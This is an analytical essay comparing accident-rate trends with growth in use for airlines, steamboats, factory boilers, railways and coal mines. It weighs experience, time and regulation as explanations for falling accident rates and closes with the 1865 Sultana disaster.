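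The rapid growth before 1975 came partly from jets replacing propeller planes, so it overstates how much air travel grew. From 1975 to 2025, flights increased 4.2-fold, doubling about every 24 years. The pandemic explains much of the slow growth in the last decade. An older IATA fact sheet, which includes turboprops, shows flights falling from 46.8 million in 2019 to 22.2 million in 2020.

Passenger numbers grew faster than flights because the average plane carried more people. Hayes estimates about 1.5 billion passengers in 1990 and 5 billion in 2024, a doubling time of about 20 years. Jet flights had a doubling time of roughly 25 years over the same period.

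Deaths fell despite this growth. By Hayes's count, accidents typically killed about 1,000 passengers a year before 2000. The average was 680 in 2000–09, 304 in 2010–19 and 137 in 2020–24. Airline accidents that killed passengers averaged 8.6 a year in 2010–19, well below Boeing's 1990s projection of a crash almost every week by 2015.

### The accidents of 2025 and 2026

Four organisations published counts of fatal accidents for 2025, ranging from three to eight. One of them, the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, released its figures in July 2026.

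| Organisation | Aircraft and flights included | Flights (millions) | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Mostly Western-built jets over 27 tonnes | 33.1 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Airbus | Mostly Western-built jets with over 40 passenger seats | 35.2 | 3 | 0.09 |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights by planes over 5.7 tonnes | 38 | 4 | 0.11 |
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops of at least 5.7 tonnes | 38.7 | 8 | 0.21 |

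Half of IATA's eight accidents involved turboprops, which the manufacturers leave out. The other four appear to be the three on Boeing's list plus the Air India crash. Boeing and Airbus will add that crash only if investigators classify its cause, which can take years. Boeing only recently added a 2016 EgyptAir crash to its count.

Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025 by ICAO's definition, but rose from seven to eight by IATA's. Neither change is strong evidence of a trend. If the risk had been the same in both years, there would still have been about a one in eleven chance that four or fewer of ICAO's 14 accidents happened in 2025.

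Deaths rose by both counts. ICAO's total rose from 296 to 387, and its rate from 65 to 78 deaths per billion passengers. The Flight Safety Foundation noted that the Air India crash accounted for 260 of the deaths, including 19 people on the ground. Without that crash, the total would have been 127.

The deaths in 2025 are consistent with the long decline. 256 Business News' *How a single Air India crash skewed 2025 aviation fatality figures* (2025) gives Cirium's count of 362 passenger deaths. With about 5 billion passengers, the rate was one death per 13.8 million boardings, almost exactly Barnett's average for 2018–22. If the risk had kept halving every nine years since then, about 250 passengers would have died in 2025. The actual count was about 110 higher, a difference of less than half the number who died aboard the Air India plane.

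Deaths in 2023 and 2024 were below this trend. It implies about 270 passenger deaths in 2024, when 238 passengers died, and more than 200 in 2023, when ICAO (2025) counted 72 deaths of all kinds. Deaths over 2023–25 combined were also below the trend. Adding 2025 to Cirium's figures for 2020–24 raises the risk from one in 27 million to about one in 22 million. It also lengthens the halving time since 2010–19 from 7 years to about 10, which is still within the historical range.

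Progress appears to have slowed before 2025. IATA's five-year average fatality risk fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2012–16 to 0.12 in 2015–19, and has stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 since. Its rate of fatal accidents has kept falling, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, but at that pace it would take about 13 years to halve.

Fatality risk can stay level while deaths per boarding fall, because it counts the loss of a small turboprop the same as the loss of a large jet. It is also uncertain, because each recent five-year average is based on the equivalent of only about 20 crashes with no survivors. If the risk halved every nine years, it would fall by about a third in five years, and random variation could hide a fall of that size.

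Rates for accidents of all kinds are less useful for judging the trend. For 2025, ICAO reports 2.2 accidents per million departures and IATA reports 1.32. IATA counts damage that costs more than $1 million or 10 percent of the plane's insured value to repair, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the dollar limit for inflation since 2005, so it now counts some accidents that would have been too minor to include then.

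IATA and ICAO have not yet published full-year figures for 2026. *More fatal aviation accidents in 2026 but fewer deaths* (Angel, 2026) counts 15 fatal accidents and 49 deaths up to 17 June, based on one aviation news site's reports. Only one of the accidents involved a commercial aircraft, and it killed two people in New York in March. The title's comparison is misleading because IATA's count for 2025 leaves out small private planes and helicopters, which were involved in most of the 2026 accidents.

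## Whether accident rates fell faster than use grew

Accident rates fell for steamboats, factory boilers, railways and airlines, but use often grew faster. American steamboats, British factory boilers and British railways had more explosions or deaths after decades of improvement than before. Deaths from factory boilers began to fall only after about 1870, and deaths of British railway passengers only after 1934. Airlines are the clearest case where the rate fell faster than use grew, at least since the 1970s.

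### The decline-to-growth ratio

The decline-to-growth ratio is the number of times the accident rate halved for each doubling of exposure. It equals the logarithm of the factor by which the rate fell, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which exposure grew. The number of accidents falls if the ratio is above 1 and rises if it is below 1.

Between 1825–29 and 1856–60, steamboat traffic grew 30.5-fold and explosions per person-mile fell 20.8-fold, so the ratio is:

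ln 20.8 ÷ ln 30.5 = 3.03 ÷ 3.42 = 0.89

Dividing the doubling time of 6.3 years by the halving time of 7.1 years gives the same answer. Asterisks in the table mark figures based on guessed exposure.

| Technology and period | Unit of the rate | Growth of exposure | Fall in the rate | Doubling time (years) | Halving time (years) | Yearly count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1825–29 to 1856–60 | Explosions per person-mile | 31-fold | 21-fold | 6.3 | 7.1 | Rose from 3.4 to 5 | 0.89 |
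| Steamboats, same years | Deaths per person-mile | 31-fold | 6.7-fold | 6.3 | 11 | Rose from 18 to 80 | 0.56 |
| British boilers, 1840s to 1860s | Deaths per horsepower | 4.1-fold* | 1.2-fold* | 10* | 70* | Rose from 21 to 71 | 0.1* |
| British boilers, 1860s to 1878–85 | Deaths per boiler-year | 2-fold* | 3.5-fold* | 17* | 10* | Fell from 71 to 41 | 1.8* |
| British railways, 1866–68 to 1934 | Passenger deaths per passenger-mile | 5.6- to 8.4-fold* | 2.3- to 3.5-fold* | 22–27* | 37–55* | Rose from 35 to 85 | 0.5–0.6* |
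| British railways, 1934 to 1996–2000 | Passenger deaths per passenger-mile | 1.2- to 1.8-fold* | 4.4- to 6.6-fold* | 77–260* | 24–30* | Fell from 85 to 23 | 3–9* |
| American railroads, 1902–04 to 1990–2003 | Passenger deaths per passenger-mile | Shrank* | 16- to 31-fold* | – | 19–24* | Fell from 380 to 9 | – |
| Airlines, 1968–77 to 2018–22 | Deaths per boarding | 8-fold* | 39-fold | 16* | 9 | Fell from about 1,000 to 200 | 1.8* |
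| Airlines, 2006–15 to 2016–25 | Fatal accidents per departure | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold | 35 | 7.6 | Fell from about 6 to 3 | 4.6 |

The steamboat mileages are estimates too, but historians built them from lists of vessels. The British railway figures in the table depend on an assumed average passenger journey of 10 to 15 miles in 1934.

For airlines, MIT gives boardings per death but not total boardings. By Paul Hayes's count, accidents typically killed about 1,000 passengers a year before 2000. If that was also true in 1968–77, there were about 350 million boardings a year then, compared with about 2.7 billion in 2018–22. Even if this guess were far off, deaths per boarding would still have fallen faster than boardings grew. Boardings would have had to grow 39-fold to keep deaths level, but jet flights only quadrupled between 1975 and 2025.

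Estimating use takes the most guesswork for factory boilers. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) lists the steam engines of one English county, Suffolk, using makers' registers, newspapers and trade directories. These engines supplied at least 5,186 horsepower in 1870, nearly three times the 1,792 in the government's factory return. Scaling up from Suffolk raised the estimate of the whole country's steam power from 2.07 million horsepower to 3.30 million.

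An error of that size affects the estimated growth rate less than the total. Engines supplied only about 35,000 to 40,000 horsepower in 1800, so the higher total shortens the doubling time over those 70 years from about 12 years to 11. In the older national estimates, horsepower rose 4.1-fold from 1850 to 1870, and the table uses that figure for the twenty years between the 1840s and the 1860s. The number of engines in Suffolk rose at a similar pace, from 66 to 305, though the county adopted steam late and may have been catching up.

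Bartrip used a Victorian dictionary of statistics to find that deaths grew faster than horsepower until about 1869, but these estimates weaken that finding. Deaths rose 3.4-fold between the 1840s and the 1860s, so if horsepower rose 4.1-fold, deaths per horsepower fell by about a sixth, which is still almost no improvement over twenty years.

As long as exposure grew, the ratio is above 1 if the count fell and below 1 if it rose, so a bad guess about exposure can't move it from one side of 1 to the other. Boiler deaths fell after the 1860s, so the ratio for boilers is above 1 for any growth in their number. It is 2.3 if the number of boilers grew by half by 1878–85, 1.8 if it doubled, and 1.4 if it quadrupled.

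Very high ratios usually mean that use hardly grew. In Boeing's figures, the ratio for recent airline accidents is 4.6 because departures rose by only 22 percent. For fatal train crashes in Britain, the ratio is about 18 between 1967–76 and 1997–2006, because train-kilometres rose by only 15 percent. The ratio is not meaningful for American railroads after 1904, because passengers travelled fewer miles at the end of the period than at the start.

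### How the start and end years change the answer

The steamboat result depends heavily on the starting period. Explosions fell from 53 in 1834–38 to 25 in 1856–60. Starting from 1834–38 instead of 1825–29 raises the ratio from 0.9 to 1.4 for explosions and from 0.56 to 1.3 for deaths. With the later start, both rates fell faster than traffic grew.

Comparing single years is even worse. In the yearly figures from Langlois and colleagues, a year in 1825–29 can be paired with a year in 1856–60 in 25 ways. The number of explosions rose in 18 of these pairs, stayed level in four and fell in three. The ratio ranges from 0.6 (1829 to 1859) to 1.1 (1826 to 1856).

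Early starting dates lower the ratio because a technology with no users has no accidents. Any series that goes back far enough begins with an accident count near zero, and the count can only rise from there. A ratio below 1 over a technology's whole history is therefore weak evidence that its safety improved slowly.

On American railroads, even the sign of the ratio depends on the years chosen. From 1889 to 1902–04, the ratio was 0.6. From 1895, an unusually safe year, to 1902–04, it was about −0.5, because the death rate rose along with traffic. From 1889 to 1909, it was at least 1.2.

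Modern airline figures have the same problem because fatal accidents are so rare that the choice of end year can change the estimated halving time by decades. IATA's *Safety Report* (2025) counts eight fatal accidents in 2022, one in 2023 and seven in 2024, on 32.0, 38.6 and 40.6 million flights. Its average for 2012–16 was one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights. Measured from that average, the halving time of the fatal accident rate is about 42 years if the comparison ends in 2022, less than 3 years if in 2023, and 14 years if in 2024.

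### Whether counts fell because growth slowed

In the comparison table, accident counts appear to have risen while use was growing quickly and fallen only once growth slowed. The early rise is nearly inevitable for a new technology, even one that is quickly becoming safer. For example, fatal accidents per million jet departures fell about sevenfold between 1959 and 1969, but the number of fatal accidents probably rose. Airbus's totals for 1965 and 1975 imply about 3.3 million jet flights in 1969, which at just under five fatal accidents per million means up to 17 that year. At the 1959 rate, 17 fatal accidents would have required nearly half a million departures, which is unlikely because regular transatlantic jet services had begun only the year before.

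The later fall in accident counts could have come from slower growth in use, a faster decline in the accident rate, or both. To separate these effects, we can recalculate the later count with only one of the two changes. The third column of the next table shows what the count would have been if use had kept growing at its earlier pace, given the actual fall in the rate. The last column shows what it would have been if the rate had kept falling at its earlier pace, given the actual growth in use.

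| Technology and period | Actual count | Count if use had kept its earlier pace | Count if the rate had kept its earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat explosions in five years, 1847–51 to 1856–60 | 68 to 25 | 46 | 65 |
| British boiler deaths per year, 1860s to 1878–85 | 71 to 41 | 69* | 120* |
| British railway passenger deaths per year, 1934 to 1996–2000 | 85 to 23 | 67–149* | 31–68* |
| Airline passenger deaths per year, 1990s to 2010–19 | 1,000 to 304 | 520* | 590* |

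For steamboats, the earlier pace is measured from 1825–29 to 1847–51, when traffic doubled every 5 years and the explosion rate halved every 10 years. For boilers and railways, it comes from the preceding row of the comparison table. For airlines, it is measured from 1968–77 to 1988–97 and relies on the same guess of about 1,000 deaths a year.

Slower traffic growth explains little of the fall in steamboat explosions. If explosions per unit of traffic had kept falling at their earlier pace, there would have been nearly as many explosions in 1856–60 as in 1847–51. Explosions also dropped sharply in 1853, when the new safety law took full effect, but traffic kept rising until 1857.

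British boilers are a stronger counterexample, since their use kept increasing while deaths fell. The figures of 69 and 120 rely on a guess that the number of boilers doubled. But even if the number had stopped growing, the earlier rate of decline would have left about 60 deaths a year, compared with the actual 41, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that guess.

British railways fit the pattern better, because passenger traffic grew far more slowly after 1934. With that slowdown, deaths would have fallen from 85 a year to between 31 and 68 even if safety had improved no faster than before. If traffic had kept growing at its earlier rate, deaths might have risen.

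Airlines are in between. Growth in boardings slowed and risk began to fall faster, and either change alone would have cut deaths by 40 to 50 percent. But growth slowed years before deaths began to fall. The doubling time for jet flights rose from 5 years in 1965–75 to 23 years in the next decade, while passenger deaths stayed near 1,000 a year until about 2000.

So the number of accidents falls more easily when use grows more slowly, but slower growth was neither necessary nor always enough. Steamboat traffic before 1850 and jet flights in 1965–75 both doubled about every five years, so the accident rate would have had to halve just as quickly to keep the number of accidents level. None of the rates in the comparison table fell that fast. The shortest halving time there is 7.1 years, for steamboat explosions, and starting from 1834–38 shortens it only to about 6. Rates can fall faster for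 a while, as the jet accident rate did when it fell sevenfold between 1959 and 1969.

### Coal mines as an outside check

European coal mines are a useful comparison because they were already large and dangerous when their records began, so their death counts did not start near zero. Murray and Silvestre's *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900* gives deaths per 10,000 workers for five countries. Output grew several-fold over the half-century, while the death rate per worker fell by between half and slightly more than three-quarters in every country except Prussia, where it rose.

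Exposure for these death rates should be measured by the number of workers rather than by output, which grew partly because each miner produced more coal. The table estimates the number of workers in the first and last year of each country's series by dividing tons of coal by tons per worker. The estimates assume steady growth between the years for which output is known, and that the 1890s trend continued after 1900. The Prussian estimates use German output, nearly all of which was Prussian.

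| Country and period | Growth of output | Growth of workforce | Change in deaths per worker | Estimated deaths per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1875–1903 | 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold | Fell 4.6-fold | 120 to 50 | 2.2 |
| Belgium, 1851–1902 | 3.9-fold | 2.9-fold | Fell 2.0-fold | 110 to 150 | 0.7 |
| France, 1853–1901 | 6.4-fold | 4.4-fold | Fell 3.8-fold | 140 to 170 | 0.9 |
| Great Britain, 1854–1903 | 4.0-fold | 4.0-fold | Fell 3.5-fold | 930 to 1,070 | 0.9 |
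| Prussia, 1852–1903 | 21-fold | 12-fold | Rose 1.2-fold | 70 to 950 | −0.1 |

Combining deaths per worker with growth in tons would have lowered the French ratio from 0.9 to 0.7. In Prussia, whether mining became safer depends on the unit. Deaths per worker rose by 17 percent, while deaths per ton fell by about a third, because a miner dug 77 percent more coal in 1903 than in 1852. The total number of deaths rose about 14-fold, whichever unit is used to calculate it.

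In four of the five countries, more miners died each year at the end than at the beginning. Prussia had the fastest growth and the worst record, as the early-growth pattern predicts. Belgium does not fit that pattern, since its workforce grew the slowest, doubling about every 33 years, but its deaths still rose. They rose because the death rate took longer to halve, about 50 years. Austria's workforce grew slightly faster than Belgium's, doubling about every 29 years, but its deaths fell by more than half.

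These comparisons use single years, so one disaster can reverse the result. The French series ends in 1901, with about 170 deaths. In March 1906, a coal dust explosion at Courrières in northern France killed 1,099 miners. If the series ended that year instead, deaths would have risen at least sevenfold since 1853, and the death rate would be higher than at the start.

The Prussian figures also suggest that growth can affect the accident rate itself. Deaths per worker rose by two-thirds between mid-century and 1870, when German output was doubling every eight or nine years. The rate then levelled off and began to fall in the mid-1880s, when output was doubling about every 17 years. In a statistical comparison of France and Prussia, Murray and Silvestre found that higher production went with a higher risk of death. They suggest that Prussian mines met rising demand by recalling temporary workers,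 who had less continuous experience and made more fatal mistakes. If growth had a similar effect on boilers or railways, the calculations above understate how much slower growth reduced accidents, because slower growth would also have caused part of the faster decline in the rate.

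## Whether safety came from experience, time or rules

Accident rates may fall because people gain experience with a technology, or because time passes. Time could matter because investigators, engineers and legislators take years to change designs and standards, and owners replace old equipment slowly, however much they use it. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts when use suddenly grows. Some rates kept falling where use had almost stopped growing, which is evidence against the simplest version of the experience explanation but does not settle the question. Some of the sharpest falls followed the introduction of particular rules.

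The experience model is a learning curve, in which the accident rate r falls as a power of all the use so far:

r = a × X^(−b)

Here X is cumulative exposure, such as all the flights ever made, a sets the overall level, and b sets how steeply the rate falls. If b is 1, the rate halves each time X doubles. If b is 0.32, it falls by a fifth. In the time model, the rate falls by a constant percentage each year, whatever happens to use:

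r = a × e^(−ct)

Here t is the number of years and c is the yearly rate of decline. When c is 0.07, the accident rate halves about every ten years.

Suppose people have used a machine 100 million times, now use it 10 million times a year, and have 10 accidents per million uses. The table compares the experience model with b equal to 1 and the time model with a halving time of ten years. The models agree if use stays level but not if it jumps tenfold.

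| Use per year | Model | Accidents per million uses after ten years | Accidents per year by then | Total accidents over the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Either | 5 | 50 | About 700 |
| 100 million | Experience | 0.9 | 91 | 2,400 |
| 100 million | Time | 5 | 500 | 7,200 |

In both models, the jump in use causes more accidents than level use would. But the experience model has a third as many accidents as the time model, because people gain in ten years the experience that would have taken a hundred at the old pace. Neither model allows for rapid growth making each use more dangerous, as may have happened in Prussian coal mines.

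### Why the models are hard to tell apart

Suppose exposure per year grows steadily at rate g, in proportion to e^(gt). After a long period of such growth, cumulative exposure grows at the same rate. In the experience model, the accident rate is then proportional to e^(−bgt), and multiplying by exposure gives the accident count:

accident count ∝ e^(gt) × e^(−bgt) = e^((1−b)gt)

The number of accidents therefore grows at a rate of (1 − b)g, and it falls only if b is greater than 1. Faster growth in use makes the number rise or fall faster but can't change its direction. In the time model the number grows at g − c, so it rises whenever g is greater than c.

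When growth is steady, the experience model gives the same results as a time model with c = bg, so the exponent b equals the ratio of decline to growth. The ratios in the comparison table, 0.89 for steamboat explosions and about 1.8 for airline deaths, are therefore rough estimates of b, but they would be the same even if experience had contributed nothing.

Economists have the same problem separating the effects of experience and time on manufacturing costs. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls as a power of the number built, a pattern now known as Wright's law. The alternative, which economists call Moore's law, is that cost falls at a steady yearly rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested both on 51 products and technologies and found that they tended to forecast about equally well,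 because cumulative production of most products grows almost exponentially. Even when yearly output fluctuates, the running total stays smooth, because one unusual year changes it very little.

Their formula for the expected squared error of a Wright's law forecast shows what would help:

expected squared error = σ² × [τ + (τ²/m) × f² / (s² + p²)]

The forecast covers τ years ahead and uses m years of past data, and σ² is the random yearly variation in costs. Cumulative production grows at an average rate of p in the past data and f in the forecast period, and s² is the variance of its past growth. If growth is constant, s is zero and f equals p, so the error is the same as for a simple time trend. More variation in past growth makes the estimate of the effect of experience more precise.

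Falling costs can also increase production, because lower prices attract buyers, just as safer flights may attract more passengers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided much of this reverse causation by studying American military production in the Second World War, when output depended mainly on the needs of the battlefield. Output also rose and fell abruptly, which made it easier to separate the effects of experience and time. Ford's production of one model of armoured car reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the next spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling. Across three datasets, one covering more than 500 products, experience and time each explained roughly half of the fall in costs.

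### What happened when traffic growth slowed

Airline accidents allow a similar test, because the growth of jet traffic slowed sharply after 1975. If experience drove safety and b stayed constant, the risk should have taken longer to halve as growth slowed. The table compares Barnett's deaths per boarding with cumulative jet flights. The flight totals are estimated from Airbus's figures for every tenth year, with rough allowances for flights before 1965 and for the pandemic. Each row covers the time from the midpoint of one period to the midpoint of the next.

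| Periods compared | Growth of cumulative jet flights | Fall in deaths per boarding | b needed to explain the fall | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 to 1978–87 | 3.8-fold | 2.1-fold | 0.6 | 9 |
| 1978–87 to 1988–97 | 2.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.8 | 13 |
| 1988–97 to 1998–2007 | 1.7-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.3 | 9 |
| 1998–2007 to 2008–17 | 1.6-fold | 2.9-fold | 2.3 | 6 |
| 2008–17 to 2018–22 | 1.35-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.8 | 9 |

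The halving time varied without a clear trend, while the value of b that the experience model needs to explain the decline roughly tripled. Some of that increase arises because the count starts with the first jets, when airlines already had decades of experience with propeller planes. Adding 50 million earlier flights raises the first value of b to about 1.0, but the last two are still about 2.5 and 1.9. The time model fits these figures better than the experience model with a constant b.

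The fall in Britain's rate of train crashes is even harder to explain by experience alone. On Evans's trend, fatal crashes per train-kilometre became roughly 50 times rarer between 1967 and 2019, while trains ran about 25 billion kilometres. If b were 1, cumulative distance would have had to grow 50-fold, so trains could have run only about half a billion kilometres before 1967, or 14 months' worth at the traffic of the time. If b were 2, they could have run only about nine years' worth, but by 1967 Britain had had passenger railways for more than 130 years.

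The experience model fits the early years of a technology better than a constant yearly decline does. Accident rates fell fastest in the first decade of jets, when flights were also increasing fastest, and in the first decades of British railways. But new machines also have obvious faults, which engineers might have fixed just as quickly with fewer flights or journeys.

### Duffey and Saull's learning hypothesis

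Romney Duffey, of Atomic Energy of Canada, and John Saull, of the International Federation of Airworthiness, make the boldest claim for experience. Duffey and Saull (2009), in *Managing and Predicting Maritime and Offshore Risk*, propose that a single learning curve describes every technology that people operate. They assume that people learn from their mistakes, so the accident rate falls in proportion to how far it is above the lowest achievable rate:

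dλ/dε = −k(λ − λ_m)

Here λ is the accident rate, ε is accumulated experience, k is the speed of learning and λ_m is the lowest achievable rate. Solving the equation gives:

λ = λ_m + (λ_0 − λ_m) × e^(−kε)

The rate starts at λ_0, falls quickly at first and then levels off at λ_m.

The best argument for the hypothesis is the range of accidents it appears to describe. Duffey and Saull fit curves of this shape to ship losses, oil spills and accidents on British merchant and fishing vessels, and report similar patterns in aviation, medicine and mining. They attribute the similarity to human errors common to all these activities. For British vessels from 1994 to 2004, their curve levels off at 0.05 accidents per vessel a year, or one per 175,000 hours. They put the lowest rates in other industries, including aviation, at about one per 100,000 to 200,000 hours. If they are right, analysts can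 forecast a new technology's accident rate from its early record and expected use.

Duffey and Saull plotted the fatal accident rates of 114 airlines, which together flew about 725 million hours between 1970 and 2000, against each airline's accumulated hours. The points lie along a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales. The line also passes near the points for Concorde, with one crash in about 90,000 flights, and the space shuttle, with two losses in 113 missions. Duffey and Saull use the line to set the starting rate at one accident divided by the experience gained before it happened.

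But arithmetic alone produces the same line. An airline with one fatal accident has an accident rate of one divided by its flying hours, so its point falls on the line whether or not the airline has learned anything. The airline data therefore can't show that experience made flying safer.

The ship data cannot separate experience from time either. Britain had roughly 1,000 merchant vessels throughout the period, so their combined experience grew by about 1,000 ship-years every year, and an accident rate that falls with ship-years also falls with time. The data do not show what the rate would have been with the same equipment and rules but less sailing.

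Duffey and Saull also choose a different measure of experience for each set of data, such as ship-years for vessel accidents and tonnes of oil transported for spills. They start counting the experience of British fishing crews in 1994, when the accident data begin, although they suggest that centuries of fishing may explain the crews' low accident rate. Because they can choose the measure and the starting point so freely, a good fit is weak evidence.

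The lowest achievable rate is also estimated from the fitted curve rather than observed. For ships over 500 tonnes worldwide, the curve levels off at 0.95 losses per thousand ship-years, although the actual rate was still nearly 2. Airlines have since done much better than the supposed limit of one accident per 200,000 hours. IATA's and ICAO's 2025 rates for accidents of all kinds work out at one per 900,000 to 1.5 million hours, assuming an average flight of two hours.

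It is also hard to see what could disprove the hypothesis, because Duffey and Saull have an explanation for every possible trend. They interpret a level accident rate as either the lowest achievable rate or a failure to keep learning, and a rising rate as forgetting.

### What airlines and railroads learn from accidents

A more direct test is whether companies become safer after their own accidents. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Its main analysis has 1,781 observations, each covering one airline in one year. It leaves out airlines with no accidents or incidents in the previous three years, where an incident is a less serious event that affects or could affect safety. The average rate was 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures.

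Each additional recent event at an airline lowered its later rate by only about 0.04 per 100,000 departures, or 1 percent of the average, with older events counting for less. The variety of causes mattered more. When an airline's accidents and incidents each had a mix of causes one standard deviation wider, its later rate was 0.88 lower, or about a fifth of the average.

Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that accidents with varied causes lead an airline to look for deeper problems instead of blaming the pilot. At one airline, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace engine covers. These accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realised that its emphasis on punctual departures had contributed to both.

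Varied causes mainly benefited airlines with few types of aircraft. Among airlines with more diverse fleets, accident rates fell as the whole industry accumulated miles. But this measure of industry experience also rises with time, and Haunschild and Sullivan say it includes the effects of better technology and changes in regulation.

An older comparison in their paper also suggests that airlines did not need to learn everything from their own flying. Alaska Airlines had 95.5 accidents per million departures in 1957–60, compared with 24.8 for American Airlines. By 1981–86, Alaska's rate had fallen to 3.3, slightly below American's 3.8. These rates are based on small accident counts, but a small airline could catch up by buying the same aircraft and following the same rules as a large one.

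Newswise describes a study of 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 by Madsen and researchers at Georgetown University. The airlines became safer after their own accidents and after those of other airlines, but they learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious. Near misses could teach airlines more, because they are much more common than accidents.

Railroads also seem to learn from one another. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) covers the accident costs of large US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was well above or below the level it aimed for, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads.

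Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, used data on the same industry and years and found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own. Much of this learning came through new regulations and outside agencies' safety recommendations. A rule can pass on the lesson of one company's accident to the others, so experience and rules are not always competing explanations.

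### A flaw in studies of learning from failure

These results may overstate how much companies learn. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed that a common statistical method produces evidence of learning even from random data. The method estimates the chance of failure from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 sets of 1,000 attempts, in which each attempt had a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. The method usually produced a statistically significant effect of past failures.

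The problem comes from the order of events. Between failures, successes accumulate while the number of past failures stays the same, and each such stretch ends in a failure. The method therefore makes failure appear more likely as successes accumulate. To balance this, it makes failure appear less likely as past failures accumulate, which looks like learning. A separate problem with running totals makes the usual significance tests unreliable.

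Bennett and Snyder applied the method to records of American liver transplants. The apparent benefit of earlier deaths was only half as large in the real data as in random data. A better test, which looked at whether the previous patient had died within a day, showed no sign of learning, and if anything the next patient was more likely to die after such a death. This result does not rule out slower learning, because a hospital may have only days between operations, while an airline can spend months investigating a crash.

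The journal that published their paper gave it a prize in 2026. The awards committee said the flaw had "shaped an entire literature's conclusions" about how organisations learn (quoted in Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026). Bennett and Snyder list Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study and the 2007 railroad study as using similar methods.

This problem affects the airline study less than some others, because the study counts events from the previous three years instead of an airline's whole history. But chance can still look like learning, because an airline that has had unusually many accidents through bad luck will probably have fewer afterwards, even if it changes nothing. The estimated effect is only 1 percent per event, so the study is weak evidence that accidents alone made airlines safer.

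### Rules and new equipment

The best evidence that rules improve safety is a sudden drop in accidents that neither model predicts. In the first year of full enforcement of the 1852 steamboat law, explosions fell by two-thirds while cumulative person-miles rose by only about a tenth. Elvik used a more general test for road deaths, fitting a trend to the years before a turning point and checking whether it predicted the years after. If the predictions are consistently wrong, something changed the trend. The test can't identify the cause, since new equipment and new rules are often introduced together.

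Changes in economic regulation seem to have mattered much less for airlines. In 1978 the United States began to let airlines set their own fares and routes, which raised fears that competition would make them skimp on safety. The Cato Institute, which favours deregulation, cites research by the economist Nancy Rose showing that accident rates from 1978 to 1986 stayed close to the earlier trend or slightly below it. Safety rules remained in force, so her findings do not show that airlines would have been as safe without them.

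An airline's finances may also affect its safety. *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose's study of 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986, found that less profitable airlines had more accidents. However, Haunschild and Sullivan found no significant effect of profitability in their later and larger sample.

Expected growth can itself lead to safety work. According to ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation*, the flat US accident rate of the early 1990s worried the airline industry, which expected traffic to double in 15 to 20 years and feared that more crashes would alarm the public. Safety work done for this reason would make accident rates fall as traffic grew, even if pilots and engineers learned nothing from the extra flights.

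The effect of time may largely come from new equipment. In a review of manufacturing research, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe a study in which the effect of calendar time disappeared or reversed once the analysis accounted for the age of factories' machinery. Airlines and railways also replace equipment over decades, which would help explain why their accident rates can keep falling when traffic hardly grows.

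Railroad groups credit equipment for much of the recent improvement in the United States. According to the Mineta Transportation Institute, accidents caused by faulty track have fallen 49 percent per unit of use since 2005, partly because of private investment and new inspection tools. The institute argues that outdated inspection rules have slowed further progress. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, also credits technology and better procedures for the long decline in railroad accidents, but it finds that progress has slowed considerably since 1985 and that these measures have limits when used separately.

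Regulators can take decades to make a rule even when a danger is well understood. In the 1980s the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended limits on rail wear. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) report that regulators had still not adopted such limits when a passenger train derailed in Montana, killing people on board. Investigators found that the limits would have required the railroad to replace the rail involved. The Board repeated its recommendation in July 2023. Its website showed no further response from the regulator by 18 December 2025, according to Carrier Management (2026), and the railroads' main trade group was asking for fewer compulsory track inspections by people.

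## What a falling rate leaves out

An accident rate is an average over past use, so it can leave out disasters too rare to have happened yet and faults in machines that have just entered service. A rate based on few accidents is also much less certain than its decimal places suggest.

### Rare disasters

The steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis on 27 April 1865 while taking Union soldiers home from Confederate prison camps. The rate of boiler explosions per person-mile had fallen greatly over the preceding decades. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *Sultana (Steamboat)* says the boat had room for 376 people, but by some reports almost 2,400 men boarded. American Battlefield Trust's *The Sultana Disaster* says the boilers had new patches and several officers had worried about the load. Another officer refused to divide the men between boats.

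The Trust puts the deaths at 1,195, while ASME's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History* estimates 1,500 to 1,900. HSB, the Hartford boiler insurer, calls the explosion the worst boiler disaster in history. Even the lowest figure is about eight times the number who died on the *Moselle* in 1838 and equals 15 years of explosion deaths on the western rivers at the pace of the late 1850s.

If the *Sultana* had exploded in 1856–60, explosions in those years would have risen from 25 to 26, and the explosion rate by 4 percent. The death rate would have quadrupled, from 29 to at least 117 per billion person-miles, higher than in 1847–51. Overcrowding accounts for most of the difference. If 376 people had been aboard and the same share had died, the toll would have been about 200. Deaths per explosion had already been rising for decades as boats carried more people, but the earlier record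 gave no sign of a toll this large.

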